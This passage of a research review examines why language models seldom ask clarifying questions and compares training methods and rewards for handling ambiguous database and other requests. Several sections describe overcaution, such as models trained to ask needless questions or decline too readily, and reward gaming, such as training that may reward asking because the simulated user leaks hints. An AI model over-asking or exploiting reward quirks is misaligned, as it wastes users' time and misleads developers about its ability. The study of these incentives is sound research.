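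A reward model trained on the raters' combined scores mostly failed to reflect such disagreement. On pairs where raters had strong preferences on both sides, it still scored the chosen reply 1.34 points higher on average on a five-point scale, compared with 1.57 where raters agreed. A language model trained to maximise this reward model's scores would therefore learn to commit to one side. *Diverging Preferences* also identifies cases where language models acting as judges unduly penalised a reply for asking the user to clarify. Those judges were scoring a benchmark, but developers use similar judges to produce preference data.

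This makes the explanation plausible, but testing whether preference training reduces asking requires comparing the same model before and after the training.

### What "Grounding Gaps" found

Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues provided the first direct evidence in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (2023). They took 100 conversations from each of three collections, in which people taught English, gave emotional support or asked for donations to charity. For each message by the teacher, supporter or persuader, they gave a model the preceding conversation and had it write the next message. GPT-4 then classified the human and model messages.

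They looked for three kinds of message. A *follow-up question* asks for more about something already understood, such as whether someone is happy about their new job. A *clarification* checks what the other person meant. For example, when a student said she was the leader of her class, the teacher asked whether that was like a head girl. An *acknowledgement*, such as "I see", only signals understanding.

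On average, ChatGPT 3.5's messages were 77.5% less likely than the human ones to be of any of these kinds. In the teaching conversations, teachers asked for clarification in 3.8% of their messages and the model in 0.6%. In the support conversations, human supporters asked in 3.1% of theirs and the model never did.

To look for the cause, Shaikh and colleagues took the open model Mistral 7B and fine-tuned it on example conversations from a dataset called UltraChat. They then applied DPO with preferences from another dataset, UltraFeedback. They also tested existing versions of Llama 7B trained on human preferences, either with DPO or with PPO, a reinforcement-learning method that uses a separate reward model. These are the percentages of messages of each kind in the emotional-support conversations, with 95% intervals for Mistral:

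| Who wrote the messages | Follow-ups | Clarifications | Acknowledgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human supporters | 27.9 | 3.05 | 12.9 |
| Mistral, supervised fine-tuning | 20.0 ± 3.1 | 0.47 ± 0.5 | 12.1 ± 3.4 |
| Mistral, then DPO | 16.0 ± 2.7 | 0.93 ± 0.8 | 19.1 ± 4.1 |
| Llama, before either stage | 15.6 | 3.01 | 15.3 |
| Llama, supervised fine-tuning | 15.2 | 2.24 | 16.7 |
| Llama, then DPO | 11.2 | 2.11 | 16.1 |
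| Llama, then PPO | 12.1 | 2.58 | 14.1 |

Follow-up questions became rarer after preference training in both models, although Mistral's intervals overlap. Clarifications, which are much closer to the questions a database assistant should ask, show no such pattern. Mistral's rate doubled after DPO, but only from about five clarifications to about ten in roughly 1,100 supporter messages. Llama's rate barely moved with DPO and rose with PPO. Its largest drop came earlier, during supervised fine-tuning.

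Shaikh and colleagues conclude that preference training erodes these behaviours, based largely on another measure, Cohen's kappa. It measures how closely a model matches humans in where it uses each kind of message, after allowing for chance. They saved ten versions of Mistral during DPO and found that agreement fell as training went on, with a correlation of −0.78 for clarifications. They found no such trend during supervised fine-tuning.

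A model can agree less with people about when to ask without asking less often, and both matter to users. But the evidence for worse timing is also thin. Mistral's agreement on clarifications fell from 12.4 ± 16.1 to 9.8 ± 12.7 on a scale where 100 is perfect, so both figures are hard to distinguish from chance. The ten versions come from a single training run, so the correlation is weaker evidence than it would be from ten separate runs. Shaikh and colleagues also started DPO from the fine-tuned version that agreed best with the human supporters, and one would expect some decline from the best of ten noisy results.

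In the UltraFeedback training data, 13.8% of the preferred replies contain a question, compared with 18.4% of the rejected ones. DPO on these pairs could therefore teach a model to favor replies without questions. However, the count includes every kind of question, even an offer of more help after a complete answer. Rejected replies may also contain more questions because weaker models wrote them. And since a language model supplied the preferences, the difference is weak evidence of how human raters behave.

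Later work states the result more strongly than these data support. *STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024) cites Shaikh and colleagues for a negative relationship between preference training and a model's attempts to ask follow-up questions or show acknowledgement, but acknowledgements rose from 12% to 19% in the Mistral comparison. Su and Cardie also suggest that current rewards teach models to hide their awareness of ambiguity, but they didn't test the effect of training.

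### Judging a question by its result

If the trouble is that raters can't see what a question leads to, the remedy is to show them. Zhang, Knox and Choi did this with simulated users and factual questions from AmbigQA. When a model asked a clarifying question, a simulated user with a particular answer in mind replied, and the model then gave its final answer. They repeated this for *k* users with different expected answers and scored the question by

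$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \text{match}(\hat{y}_i, y_i),$$

where *y*<sub>*i*</sub> is the answer user *i* expected, *ŷ*<sub>*i*</sub> is the answer that user received, and the match is 1 if they agree and 0 otherwise. A direct answer gets a score in the same way, except that every user receives the same answer. Ties go to the direct answer, to discourage needless questions.

The film request is scored with two users, one for each reading. The answer $2.00 is right for one of them, so it scores ½. Asking how to weigh the rentals scores 1 if the model then gives each user the right number, so the label favors the question. If the model gets one of the two calculations wrong, asking also scores ½, and the tie goes to the direct answer. The label therefore favors asking only when the model can use the reply correctly.

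The method needs users who mean different things by the same question, as well as raters who see the later turns. If the only rater wanted $2.00, a clarifying question and a direct answer would both succeed, and the rater would prefer the answer. Ordinary datasets don't guarantee such a mix of users.

To compare labels, Zhang and colleagues first fine-tuned three small models to ask clarifying questions, then sampled six questions from the model for each request. They applied DPO to pairs of these questions, and changed only how they chose the better one. One version used an existing reward model trained on more than 3.8 million preferences between single replies. Another used the score above. The table shows how well the final answers matched the expected ones, on a scale from 0 to 100:

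| Model | Fine-tuned to ask | DPO with the reward model | DPO with labels based on results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 25.9 | 28.3 | 32.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 31.5 | 30.9 | 36.5 |
| Gemma 7B | 28.8 | 29.5 | 33.9 |

Labels based on results were better by 4.4 to 5.6 points with the same training method and candidate questions. The reward model helped Llama 2 but made little difference to the other two models. Preferences between single replies seem to be a poor guide to which question is most useful.

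All the candidates in that comparison were questions, so it doesn't show whether such preferences discourage asking. Zhang and colleagues tested the choice between asking and answering in a separate experiment, where the candidates included a direct answer. After DPO with labels based on results, Llama 2 asked for clarification on 56% of the test questions, up from 12%. Llama 3 rose from 40% to 57% and Gemma from 43% to 61%. Preference training can therefore make a model ask more. The experiment didn't include a version trained on ordinary single-reply preferences, so it doesn't show whether those would have made the models ask less.

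The form of DPO explains why the same method could push either way. For a request *x* with a preferred reply *y*<sub>w</sub> and a rejected reply *y*<sub>l</sub>, it minimises

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

Here *π* is the probability the model assigns to a reply, *π*<sub>ref</sub> is the probability the fixed copy assigns to it, *σ* is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and *β* controls how far the model may move from the copy. The formula does not distinguish questions from answers. If the $2.00 reply is *y*<sub>w</sub> and the clarifying question is *y*<sub>l</sub>, training favours the guess over the question, and swapping the labels reverses this.

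Better labels still didn't make the models good at recognising ambiguity. Judged by AmbigQA's labels, the trained Llama 2 chose correctly between asking and answering 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for asking equally often but at random. Questions also improved the answers to unambiguous requests, which should need no clarification. Llama 2 scored 25.4 on these when it answered directly, and 38.3 when it always asked and had been trained using DPO with labels based on results. The simulated user knew the expected answer, and although Zhang and colleagues discarded replies that contained it, the remaining replies could still have given useful hints. Training may therefore have rewarded asking partly because it produced hints.

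The training method can matter too. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) compares ways of training a model to work out what a user is referring to, which sometimes takes several questions. When three questions were needed, a model trained with ArCHer, a reinforcement-learning method, stopped asking at the right time in only 34% of cases, compared with 67% for supervised fine-tuning and 83% for BACE, another reinforcement-learning method. The ArCHer model's usual error was to answer one question too early. A suitable reward makes it possible for a model to learn when to ask but doesn't guarantee that it will.

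### Evidence that preference training doesn't hurt

*Learning to Clarify* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2024) presents ACT, a method for teaching models when to ask clarifying questions. Most of its experiments start from Zephyr, a version of Mistral 7B already instruction-tuned on UltraChat and then trained with DPO on UltraFeedback. Shaikh and colleagues followed essentially the same recipe, so if it damages a model's ability to ask at the right time, Zephyr should be a poor starting point.

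Zephyr did better than Mistral, the model it was built from, when Chen and colleagues fine-tuned both on 50 conversations from PACIFIC, a collection of questions about financial tables and text, some of which need clarification. They scored the choice between asking and answering with macro F1, which averages performance on the two actions, so a model can't do well by always answering. Zephyr scored 69.0 and Mistral 57.7. Zephyr also gave better final answers after asking, scoring 43.5 against 27.7. When they used ACT instead of ordinary fine-tuning, the gap in macro F1 narrowed to 82.2 against 75.7.

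Zephyr's advantage counts against the idea that preference training does lasting damage. But it is weak evidence about preference training alone, because Zephyr was also trained on UltraChat's conversations, which could account for the whole advantage. Chen and colleagues report one score for each model, without confidence intervals.

In the Zephyr comparison, the models were also measured after seeing examples of when to ask. A model might ask less by default after preference training and still learn quickly from new examples, so Shaikh and colleagues' results and the Zephyr comparison could both be right.

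### Other reasons a model might not ask

The shortage of clarifying questions could instead come from the example replies used in supervised fine-tuning. Only 11.8% of UltraChat samples contain a question from the assistant, and only some of those questions are clarifying. The usual text-to-SQL examples contain no clarifying questions. A model that imitates such replies will mostly answer rather than ask. The Llama results fit this explanation, since clarifications fell from 3.0% to 2.2% of messages during supervised fine-tuning, before preference training began.

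Rewards for correct answers could have a similar effect whatever raters prefer, since a rule that accepts only one reading favours guessing over asking.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on such rewards. It tests whether models hold back from a definite answer when a question has none, for example when an owner asks how much medicine to give a dog without stating its weight. Asking for the weight, expressing doubt and replying "I don't know" all count as holding back.

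One test used Tülu 3, an open series of models saved after each stage of training: supervised fine-tuning, DPO, and reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. Compared with the original Llama 3.1 model, the training as a whole made models hold back from answering more often when they should, except when the context lacked a necessary detail. The reinforcement learning stage made them hold back less. Models fine-tuned for step-by-step reasoning also did 24% worse at this on average than their ordinary counterparts. They often invented the missing detail, even when they had expressed uncertainty in their written reasoning.

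These results suggest that training for correct answers is at least as likely as preference training to discourage clarifying questions. They don't measure clarifying questions separately, though, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. Kirichenko and colleagues also treat unclear intent, the category closest to an open request, separately from missing context, so the exception they found may not apply to unclear intent.

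Reinforcement learning with checked results doesn't necessarily cause this problem. *Abstain-R1* (2026) also rewards the model for declining an unanswerable question and explaining what is wrong with it. Both behaviours improved during training, as did the accuracy of its answers.

A third possible cause is the instructions a model receives when people use it. Su and Cardie's models, which rarely asked, had been told to answer AmbigQA's questions directly. In *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025), a prompted model that could answer, ask or give several answers tended to ask too often on the same dataset. The models differ, so the comparison is loose, but a low rate of asking under one prompt doesn't mean that a model has lost the ability to ask. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) also finds that the choice varies a lot with the instructions and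 the type of model. Ta and colleagues changed two models' behaviour with prompts alone. Some prompts helped the models reach the right meaning more often, while a single worked example mainly shortened the conversations.

Instructions are better at changing how often a model asks questions than when it asks them. Shaikh and colleagues told ChatGPT 3.5 to ask clarification and follow-up questions but not to overdo it. Follow-ups rose from 11% to 42% of its messages, compared with 28% for human supporters. Clarifications rose from none to 1.2%, but the model's agreement with people on where to ask for clarification was slightly worse than chance.

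A company's instructions could therefore make its assistant ask clarifying questions more or less often than the underlying model would. Such instructions can't explain the missing interpretations in SpecBridge, where models were prompted to give them.

### Does the explanation fit database questions?

The claim that preference training discourages clarifying questions appears to be untested for database requests. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of how models handle open database requests before and after preference training, or directly tested whether reward models score a silent guess above a clarifying question about a database.

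Chen and colleagues come closest, with a text-to-SQL task they made by turning clear questions from Spider into ambiguous ones. They compared supervised fine-tuning with DPO on pairs in which the preferred reply came from a larger model, whether or not it asked a question. With 50 training conversations, the DPO version chose correctly between asking and answering 72.1% of the time, compared with 77.4% for the fine-tuned version. With 100, the figures were 97.0% and 97.2%. Preferences that ignored that choice may have worked slightly worse when data were scarce, but the difference soon disappeared. Both versions started from Zephyr, which had already had preference training, and they learned from different replies, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of preference training either.

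There is also reason to doubt that raters' impatience with questions explains everything models do on databases. A rater can see the full benefit of a reply that gives both $2.00 and $1.50, with a sentence on each, without waiting for a later turn. *Diverging Preferences* also cites earlier work showing that raters tend to prefer longer replies. If these preferences were the main influence, one would expect models to avoid questions but readily list alternatives. But in SpecBridge's results, the models often left out readings they could compute.

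The model may have left out some of these choices, such as how to handle ties, because it didn't notice them, and raters can't have taught it to hide a choice it missed. Raters could still make the problem worse if they miss the choice too. For example, a rater who sees one name given as the tallest superhero has little reason to mark the answer down, even if several superheroes are tied.

Researchers could test this with existing materials. They could give SpecBridge's request sets to the versions of Tülu 3 saved after each training stage, leave each version free to ask clarifying questions, and see when the behaviour changes. Results on the specific requests would show whether a stage had also changed the model's ability to write the queries. To test the raters, researchers could show them a silent guess, a reply with both readings and a clarifying question, and collect one set of ratings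 immediately and another after the user has the final number. If single-reply rating is the cause, the clarifying question's ratings should improve much more with the delay than those of the reply with both readings.

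## Can models be trained to ask at the right time?

Developers can try to train models to ask, whatever the reason for their reluctance. A model has to learn when to ask and how to use the reply. ACT, which Chen and colleagues first posted in 2024, teaches both by having the model practise whole conversations.

Training starts from example conversations that show the right action, asking or answering, at each turn. Suppose one example contains the request for the average rental price per day, followed by a question about whether longer rentals should weigh more. ACT then works like this:

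1. A larger model, Gemini Ultra 1.0, writes a reply that takes the wrong action. Here the right action is to ask, so Gemini writes a query instead. The clarifying question and the query form a pair, with the question as the better reply.
2. The model in training writes its own reply, and a prompted language model classifies it as a question or an answer. If the action is wrong, this reply becomes the worse one in the pair.
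3. If the action is right, the conversation continues. A simulated user responds to any questions until the model gives an answer, and a program compares that answer with the reference. A correct result makes the whole conversation the better half of the pair, and an incorrect one makes it the worse half.
4. DPO updates the model on these pairs, and the process repeats with the next batch.

The third step penalises questions that don't help. If the model asks which price column to use, the reply won't settle how to weight the films. The model may then return the wrong average, in which case the conversation counts as a bad example even though asking was the right action.

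Written with a score *s* for each reply *y* to a prompt *p*, the DPO loss is

$$s(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid p)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid p)}, \qquad \text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(s(y_w) - s(y_l)\big).$$

The prompt contains the schema and the conversation so far. A reply's score rises as the model being trained becomes more likely to produce it than the starting model was, and the loss is small when the better reply scores well above the worse one.

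The size of each update depends on *σ*(*s*(*y*<sub>l</sub>) − *s*(*y*<sub>w</sub>)). This is 0.5 at the start, when both scores are zero, but only about 0.05 once the better reply scores 3 higher, so the model then learns very little from the pair. Chen and colleagues suggest that bad replies from another model may be too easy to reject because the model in training wouldn't write them anyway, which makes its own mistakes more useful.

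They tested the parts of ACT on PACIFIC, the collection of financial questions, with 50 training conversations:

| Training | Choice between asking and answering (macro F1) | Answers after asking |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 69.0 | 43.5 |
| ACT with randomly chosen actions | 63.2 | 32.8 |
| Fixed pairs of right and wrong actions | 74.8 | 40.5 |
| The same, plus the model's own replies | 81.4 | 50.1 |
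| Full ACT, with simulated conversations | 82.2 | 57.2 |

Training on the simulated conversations had little effect on when the model asked, but it improved the answers the model gave after asking by seven points. The model's timing improved through training that contrasted right and wrong actions and training on its own replies.

### What AmbigSQL tests

To test ACT on databases, Chen and colleagues needed conversations with sensible clarifying questions, but they found that an existing collection, CoSQL, contained odd ones. In one conversation, the "clarification" is an instruction to the user to ask at least three questions, apparently left over from the instructions to the dialogue writers.

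They therefore built AmbigSQL from Spider. Given each Spider question with its schema and reference query, Gemini Ultra wrote a vaguer version and a suitable clarifying question. The vaguer version could leave out which columns the user wants, which group of things the request is about, or how to present the results. For example, "Return the number of airports" became "How many are there?" The dataset keeps each original question beside its vaguer version, so half of the requests need clarification. There are 7,000 pairs for training and 1,034 for testing.

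Gemini Ultra wrote the correct query for 31.2% of the vague requests when it had to answer immediately, and for 77.0% when it also saw the clarifying question and the original request. The 31.2% suggests that some of the vague requests are still fairly easy to guess. If a request doesn't say whether to list singers from youngest to oldest or the reverse, a guess has a reasonable chance of being right.

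The next table compares ACT with supervised fine-tuning, both applied to Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model. The last row shows results for a larger model whose prompt included ten example conversations. All results are percentages.

| Training conversations | Method | Right choice to ask or answer | Execution match | Execution match after asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Fine-tuning | 77.4 | 21.9 | 13.9 |
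| 50 | ACT | 80.8 | 43.6 | 38.1 |
| 100 | Fine-tuning | 97.2 | 43.3 | 34.3 |
| 100 | ACT | 99.2 | 48.0 | 49.6 |
| 250 | Fine-tuning | 99.8 | 51.0 | 50.7 |
| 250 | ACT | 99.9 | 52.3 | 53.0 |
| 14,000 | Fine-tuning | 99.8 | 63.1 | 60.4 |
| None | Gemini 1.5 Pro, prompted | 72.1 | 63.5 | 75.2 |

After ACT training on 100 conversations, Zephyr chose correctly between asking and answering 99.2% of the time but still got more than half of the final queries wrong. Gemini 1.5 Pro made the right choice much less often but wrote the correct query more often. Zephyr's remaining problem was therefore writing SQL, which training on 100 conversations about when to ask can't do much to fix.

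ACT's lead in execution match shrinks from 21.7 points with 50 conversations to 4.7 with 100 and 1.3 with 250. The 1.3-point difference could easily be due to chance on a test of 2,068 requests. Chen and colleagues expect fine-tuning to match ACT when data are plentiful, so ACT looks most useful to a developer who has only a few dozen good conversations.

### Can a model spot these requests from their wording?

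A small model that learns to recognise ambiguity almost perfectly from 100 conversations may have learned a shortcut. The vague requests in AmbigSQL include "How many are there?" and "Tell me about the singers", and a model could tell that both need clarification without looking at the schema. Gemini also wrote all the vague requests, while the clear ones come from Spider, so a model could tell them apart by style alone.

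This is an inference from the examples and the way the dataset was built. Chen and colleagues' experiments don't distinguish recognising ambiguity from recognising a style of question. One could check by hiding the schema and training a model to classify the requests from their wording alone. If it also scored about 97%, the high scores would be little evidence that models can recognise when a request is ambiguous for a particular database.

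The skill looks much weaker on Abg-CoQA, a collection of conversations about short passages. Most of its ambiguities are unclear references, such as "his" when the passage mentions two men. About 12% of the test questions are ambiguous, so a model that never asked would score roughly 47 on macro F1. ACT scored 53.3 after training on 250 conversations. Noisy labels and the small number of ambiguous examples may explain part of the low score, but the model had clearly not learned to ask at the right time on this dataset.

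SpecBridge's requests would be a harder test of wording than AmbigSQL's. "Average rental price per day" is a complete, natural phrase, and the specific versions differ from it by only a few words.

### Training a model to return every reading

A model can also learn to show the possible answers instead of asking. In *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, Saparina and Lapata (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 to list up to five readings of a request, each with its own answer. In their reinforcement learning method, IntentRL, the model writes 16 replies to each request, and training makes replies that score above the group's average more likely.

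The reward depends on whether the training data list one correct answer or several. If *m* is the number of listed answers that the reply matches, *n* the number listed and *k* the number of answers in the reply, then

$$R_{\text{open}} = \frac{m}{n}, \qquad R_{\text{clear}} = \frac{m}{k}.$$

Two SQL queries match if they return the same result. The program gives text answers partial credit for shared words. Each listed answer can match only one answer in the reply, so writing the same query twice earns no extra credit.

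A reply to the open film request earns a reward of ½ if it gives only the average of daily prices and 1 if it gives both averages. If the request asks specifically for the average of daily prices, giving only that average earns 1 and giving both earns ½. The training data need only the correct answers, so nobody has to write clarifying questions or describe the readings.

The share of ambiguous requests in training matters as much as the reward formula. Suppose a model can write both queries but can't tell whether a request is ambiguous, and a fraction *u* of requests are. Returning both answers gives an average reward of *u* + (1 − *u*)/2, and returning one gives *u*/2 + (1 − *u*). The reward for both is higher only if *u* is above ½. In AMBROSIA's training set, 1,026 of 3,406 questions are ambiguous, or 30%, so the model should give one answer. Saparina and Lapata repeated the ambiguous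 questions until they outnumbered the clear ones three to one, which makes returning both the better choice.

These are the results on AMBROSIA's 131 ambiguous and 309 clear test questions, in percent:

| Model | Full coverage, ambiguous | Precision, ambiguous | Recall, clear | Precision, clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, prompted | 3.8 | 30.8 | 22.0 | 18.8 |
| GPT-5.4, prompted, high reasoning effort | 16.0 | 45.7 | 82.2 | 53.8 |
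| Qwen3 4B, fine-tuned | 58.8 | 75.6 | 77.7 | 74.7 |
| Qwen3 4B, IntentRL | 74.1 | 77.5 | 88.7 | 74.7 |
| IntentRL without the 3:1 balance | 9.2 | 85.0 | 84.5 | 81.7 |

Without the rebalancing, full coverage dropped from 74.1% to 9.2%, and the model mostly went back to giving one answer. Saparina and Lapata think the clear questions dominated training because they were easier and gave a steadier reward. This is consistent with the calculation above, where a single answer is the better bet when most questions are clear.

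Better handling of ambiguity explains only part of the rise from 3.8% to 74.1%. The untrained model answered only 22.0% of clear questions correctly when the prompt told it to list readings, but 56.3% with an ordinary prompt, so the listing format caused many of its failures. Training also shows a model which columns AMBROSIA's reference queries usually return, whereas GPT-5.4 had to guess them.

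Reinforcement learning also accounts for less of the gain than it appears to in the table. When the models returned answers without describing the readings, fine-tuning reached 66.4% full coverage and IntentRL reached 71.8%, a difference of about seven questions. Most of the improvement on AMBROSIA seems to come from training on suitable examples, with either method.

The descriptions still matter to a user who has to pick an answer. Three annotators judged each of 92 pairs of descriptions and answers from AMBROSIA. The description fitted the answer in 91.7% of their judgements, although training never rewarded the descriptions. Some descriptions only paraphrased the question, which wouldn't help a user choose.

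On Abg-CoQA, IntentRL found every listed answer for 61.0% of ambiguous questions, compared with 45.5% for the same model before training. But its precision on clear questions was almost unchanged at 40.7%, and it still often gave extra answers to questions that had only one. When the training data was not rebalanced, precision on clear questions rose to 82.1%, but the model found every listed answer for only 15.5% of ambiguous questions. The balance of the training data therefore affects whether the model tends to miss valid readings or add needless ones.

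Saparina and Lapata also compared IntentRL with ACT on Abg-CoQA. IntentRL's answers were closer in meaning to the expected ones, with a similarity of 83.0 against 75.1 for ACT. But the two results come from different models and different amounts of training data. ACT's result used 250 training conversations, while IntentRL's used all 6,468 training questions, so the comparison doesn't show that listing answers is easier to learn than asking.

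A list of readings can also help a model ask. In another experiment, an untrained Qwen3 4B wrote a clarifying question, a larger model simulated the possible replies, and Qwen answered the original question for each reply. Its answers covered every reading for 8.4% of AMBROSIA's ambiguous questions. When Qwen first saw the readings and answers from IntentRL, the figure rose to 59.5%. Knowing the possible readings seems to be the hard part of asking a useful question.

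### What should a question earn?

ACT rewards a question only through the conversation that follows. Two designs from 2026 score the question itself. Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026), in *When and What to Ask*, introduce AskBench, which removes details from questions in mathematics, medicine and other subjects and keeps a checklist of what is missing. For a patient with chest pain, the list might include the patient's age and a history of diabetes. A language model acts as judge and gives these rewards:

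| Turn | What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Before the last | Gives a final answer | −2.0 |
| Before the last | Asks about nothing on the list | −0.8 |
| Before the last | Asks about some of the list | 0.8 |
| Before the last | Asks about the whole list | 1.0 |
| Last | Answers correctly | 1.0 |
| Last | Answers wrongly | −1.0 |
| Last | Is still asking | −2.0 |

A model with 7 billion parameters answered 33.2% of AskBench's incomplete questions correctly before training and 61.5% afterwards. The share of cases in which it obtained all the missing details before answering rose from 21.4% to 67.9%.

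Without this training, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 56.7% right but obtained all the details in only 12.4% of cases, so many of the missing details were either unnecessary or possible to guess. The reward still gives −2.0 for any early answer, even a correct one, so it can teach a model to ask for details that make no difference.

On IN3, a collection of vague and clear tasks for AI assistants, the model asked about 94.1% of the vague tasks after training, up from 64.7%, but answered only 62.5% of the clear ones directly, down from 100%. The reported rates for clear tasks are all multiples of one eighth, so there may have been as few as eight of them. Zhao and colleagues regard the result as a bias towards caution that developers can adjust.

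CIGAsk rewards the information that a reply adds. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, use a frozen copy of the model to measure how likely the correct answer *y*\* is with and without the user's reply:

$$\text{gain} = \log P_{\text{ref}}(y^* \mid \text{with reply}) - \log P_{\text{ref}}(y^* \mid \text{without reply}).$$

The reward for the question is 0.3 times this gain. If a reply raises the probability of the right average from 50% to 90%, the gain is log(0.9/0.5) ≈ 0.59 and the reward is about 0.18. A vague question gets almost no reward. In one example, a user asks for a company's operating loss carryforward, and the table has figures for two years. The user responds to "Could you provide more context?" by repeating the request, but answers a question about the period with the missing date.

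The gain can't reward a question that the model never asks, so CIGAsk adds a bonus at the end of the conversation. The model gets 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous request and loses 0.3 for failing to ask. It also loses 0.3 for asking about a clear request. On PACIFIC, Li and colleagues removed each part in turn:

| Version | Answer score | Asks about ambiguous requests | Asks about clear requests |
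|---|---|---|---|
| Full CIGAsk | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |
| Without the bonus | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| Without the information reward | 0.744 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| Without either | 0.683 | 8.7% | 3.5% |

The bonus has by far the larger effect on how often the model asks. The version without either part earned a reward only for its final answer and rarely asked, even though it could continue the conversation after asking.

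Only 16% of PACIFIC's requests are ambiguous. If the test set has the same share, the full model asked questions in response to about 270 ambiguous requests and 430 clear ones. About three in five of its questions would then be unnecessary, although Li and colleagues describe the model as strongly selective. The information reward may contribute to this. The simulated user knows the precise intent, so even its reply to a needless question can make the right answer more likely. If a reply makes the right answer more than about 2.7 times as likely, the information reward exceeds 0.3, which cancels the penalty before the rewards are rescaled.

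The bonus also requires a label for every training request. Where labels are missing, Li and colleagues suggest estimating ambiguity from disagreement between sampled answers. On databases, this could miss many open requests, because models tend to interpret a request the same way each time.

*Abstain-R1* covers unanswerable questions, which it distinguishes from ambiguous ones, but they raise a similar problem of how cautious a model should be. Besides a reward for correct formatting, the model gets 1 for a right answer to an answerable question, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for "I don't know". If the question is unanswerable, it gets 0.3 for "I don't know" and another 0.7 if it correctly explains what is missing.

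The −1 penalty keeps the model from declining too often. Suppose the model would get a hard question right only 10% of the time if it were answerable, and its explanations are right half the time. With the penalty, declining earns more on average than answering only if the chance that the question is unanswerable exceeds about 63%. Without the penalty, that threshold falls to about 13%. Since roughly 30% of the training questions are unanswerable, a model trained without the penalty that couldn't tell which ones they were would do best to decline every question this hard.

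### One open and one clear request under each reward

The same kind of calculation shows what each design encourages for database requests, assuming that the model always writes correct SQL, that a guess at the meaning of the open film request is right half the time, and that the user's reply to a question makes the intended meaning clear. The calculation compares giving a single answer with asking a question or, for IntentRL, with returning both averages. The CIGAsk figures leave out the information reward.

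| Reward | Open: one answer | Open: ask or show both | Clear: one answer | Clear: ask or show both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct final answer only | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| AskBench, first turn | −2.0 | 1.0 | −2.0 | −0.8 |
| CIGAsk | 0.2 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| IntentRL | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

If only the final answer counts and the conversation can continue after a question, a needless question doesn't lower the score, so a model that asks every time gets full marks. If asking ends the conversation with no reward, guessing scores higher. AskBench's reward applies to questions with missing details. The clear column extends it to a request with no missing details, where even a pointless question scores higher than the right answer. A developer using this reward would therefore need a separate rule for clear requests.

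CIGAsk and IntentRL favour the right behaviour on both kinds of request, but a model often can't tell which kind it has. Under CIGAsk, asking earns more reward on average once the chance that the request is open exceeds about 21%. Under IntentRL, showing both answers earns more once that chance exceeds 50%. The rewards therefore influence how readily a model interrupts the user, whether or not the developer had that in mind. Li and colleagues advise developers to adjust the bonus to their own users' requests.

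The rule Xu and colleagues propose for SpecBridge is stricter than IntentRL's because a model would earn nothing for returning only one reading of an open request. If a model lost half the reward for each needless alternative it gave to a specific request, showing both readings would earn more reward on average than showing one whenever the chance of an open request exceeded one third. SpecBridge's request sets would also make it harder for a model to learn from the style of the requests.

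Nobody has tested this proposal, and the all-or-nothing reward could make learning slow. The untrained Qwen3 model returned every reading for only 3.8% of AMBROSIA's ambiguous questions. At that rate, more than half of all groups of 16 replies would earn no reward, leaving training with nothing to reinforce. Partial credit would make some of these groups useful, but it would also reward silently choosing a reading, which the rule is meant to discourage.

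## Does skill learned on database questions transfer?

IntentRL returned every reading for 74.1% of AMBROSIA's ambiguous test questions, but it had also trained on AMBROSIA. It may have learned to look for open points in any request, or it may only have learned AMBROSIA. Researchers speak of *transfer* when a model behaves better on data or tasks that were not in its training set. How much a result shows depends on how far the test is from the training. These are four distances, from near to far:

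| What is new in the test | Example, for a model trained on the film request |
|---|---|
| The database | The same choice between two averages, in a hospital's records |
| The kind of ambiguity | A tie for the tallest superhero |
| The benchmark | Another group's questions, with their own schemas and conventions |
| The task | A question about a document, or a bug report |

The 74.1% result shows, at most, that the skill transfers to new databases, because AMBROSIA's training and test questions have the same three types of ambiguity and follow the same conventions.

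### From AMBROSIA to AmbiQT

Saparina and Lapata also tested their AMBROSIA-trained models on AmbiQT, without further training. AmbiQT's schemas are more complex than AMBROSIA's. The last column repeats the AMBROSIA results for comparison, and all figures are percentages for ambiguous questions:

| Model | Recall, AmbiQT | Precision, AmbiQT | Full coverage, AmbiQT | Full coverage, AMBROSIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
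| Qwen3 4B, prompted | 20.5 | 27.2 | 9.3 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3 235B, prompted | 60.5 | 63.2 | 38.2 | 18.3 |
| Qwen3 4B, fine-tuned | 32.9 | 51.4 | 9.1 | 58.8 |
| Qwen3 4B, IntentRL | 66.9 | 58.2 | 49.1 | 74.1 |

Supervised fine-tuning greatly raised full coverage on AMBROSIA but did not raise it on AmbiQT. The model trained with IntentRL scored about two thirds as high on AmbiQT as on AMBROSIA. Saparina and Lapata conclude that fine-tuning taught the model AMBROSIA's database structures and query templates, while IntentRL taught it general reasoning about ambiguity.

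The two methods differ in more than the training algorithm, though. IntentRL's model writes out its reasoning before it answers, while the fine-tuned model doesn't, because AMBROSIA contains no written reasoning for it to imitate. Thinking through an unfamiliar schema might help regardless of the training algorithm.

IntentRL beats the large prompted model by 56 points on AMBROSIA but by only 11 on AmbiQT, so most of its lead on AMBROSIA seems to come from things specific to that benchmark, such as which columns the reference queries usually return. An 11-point lead is still impressive for a model with about a sixtieth of the parameters.

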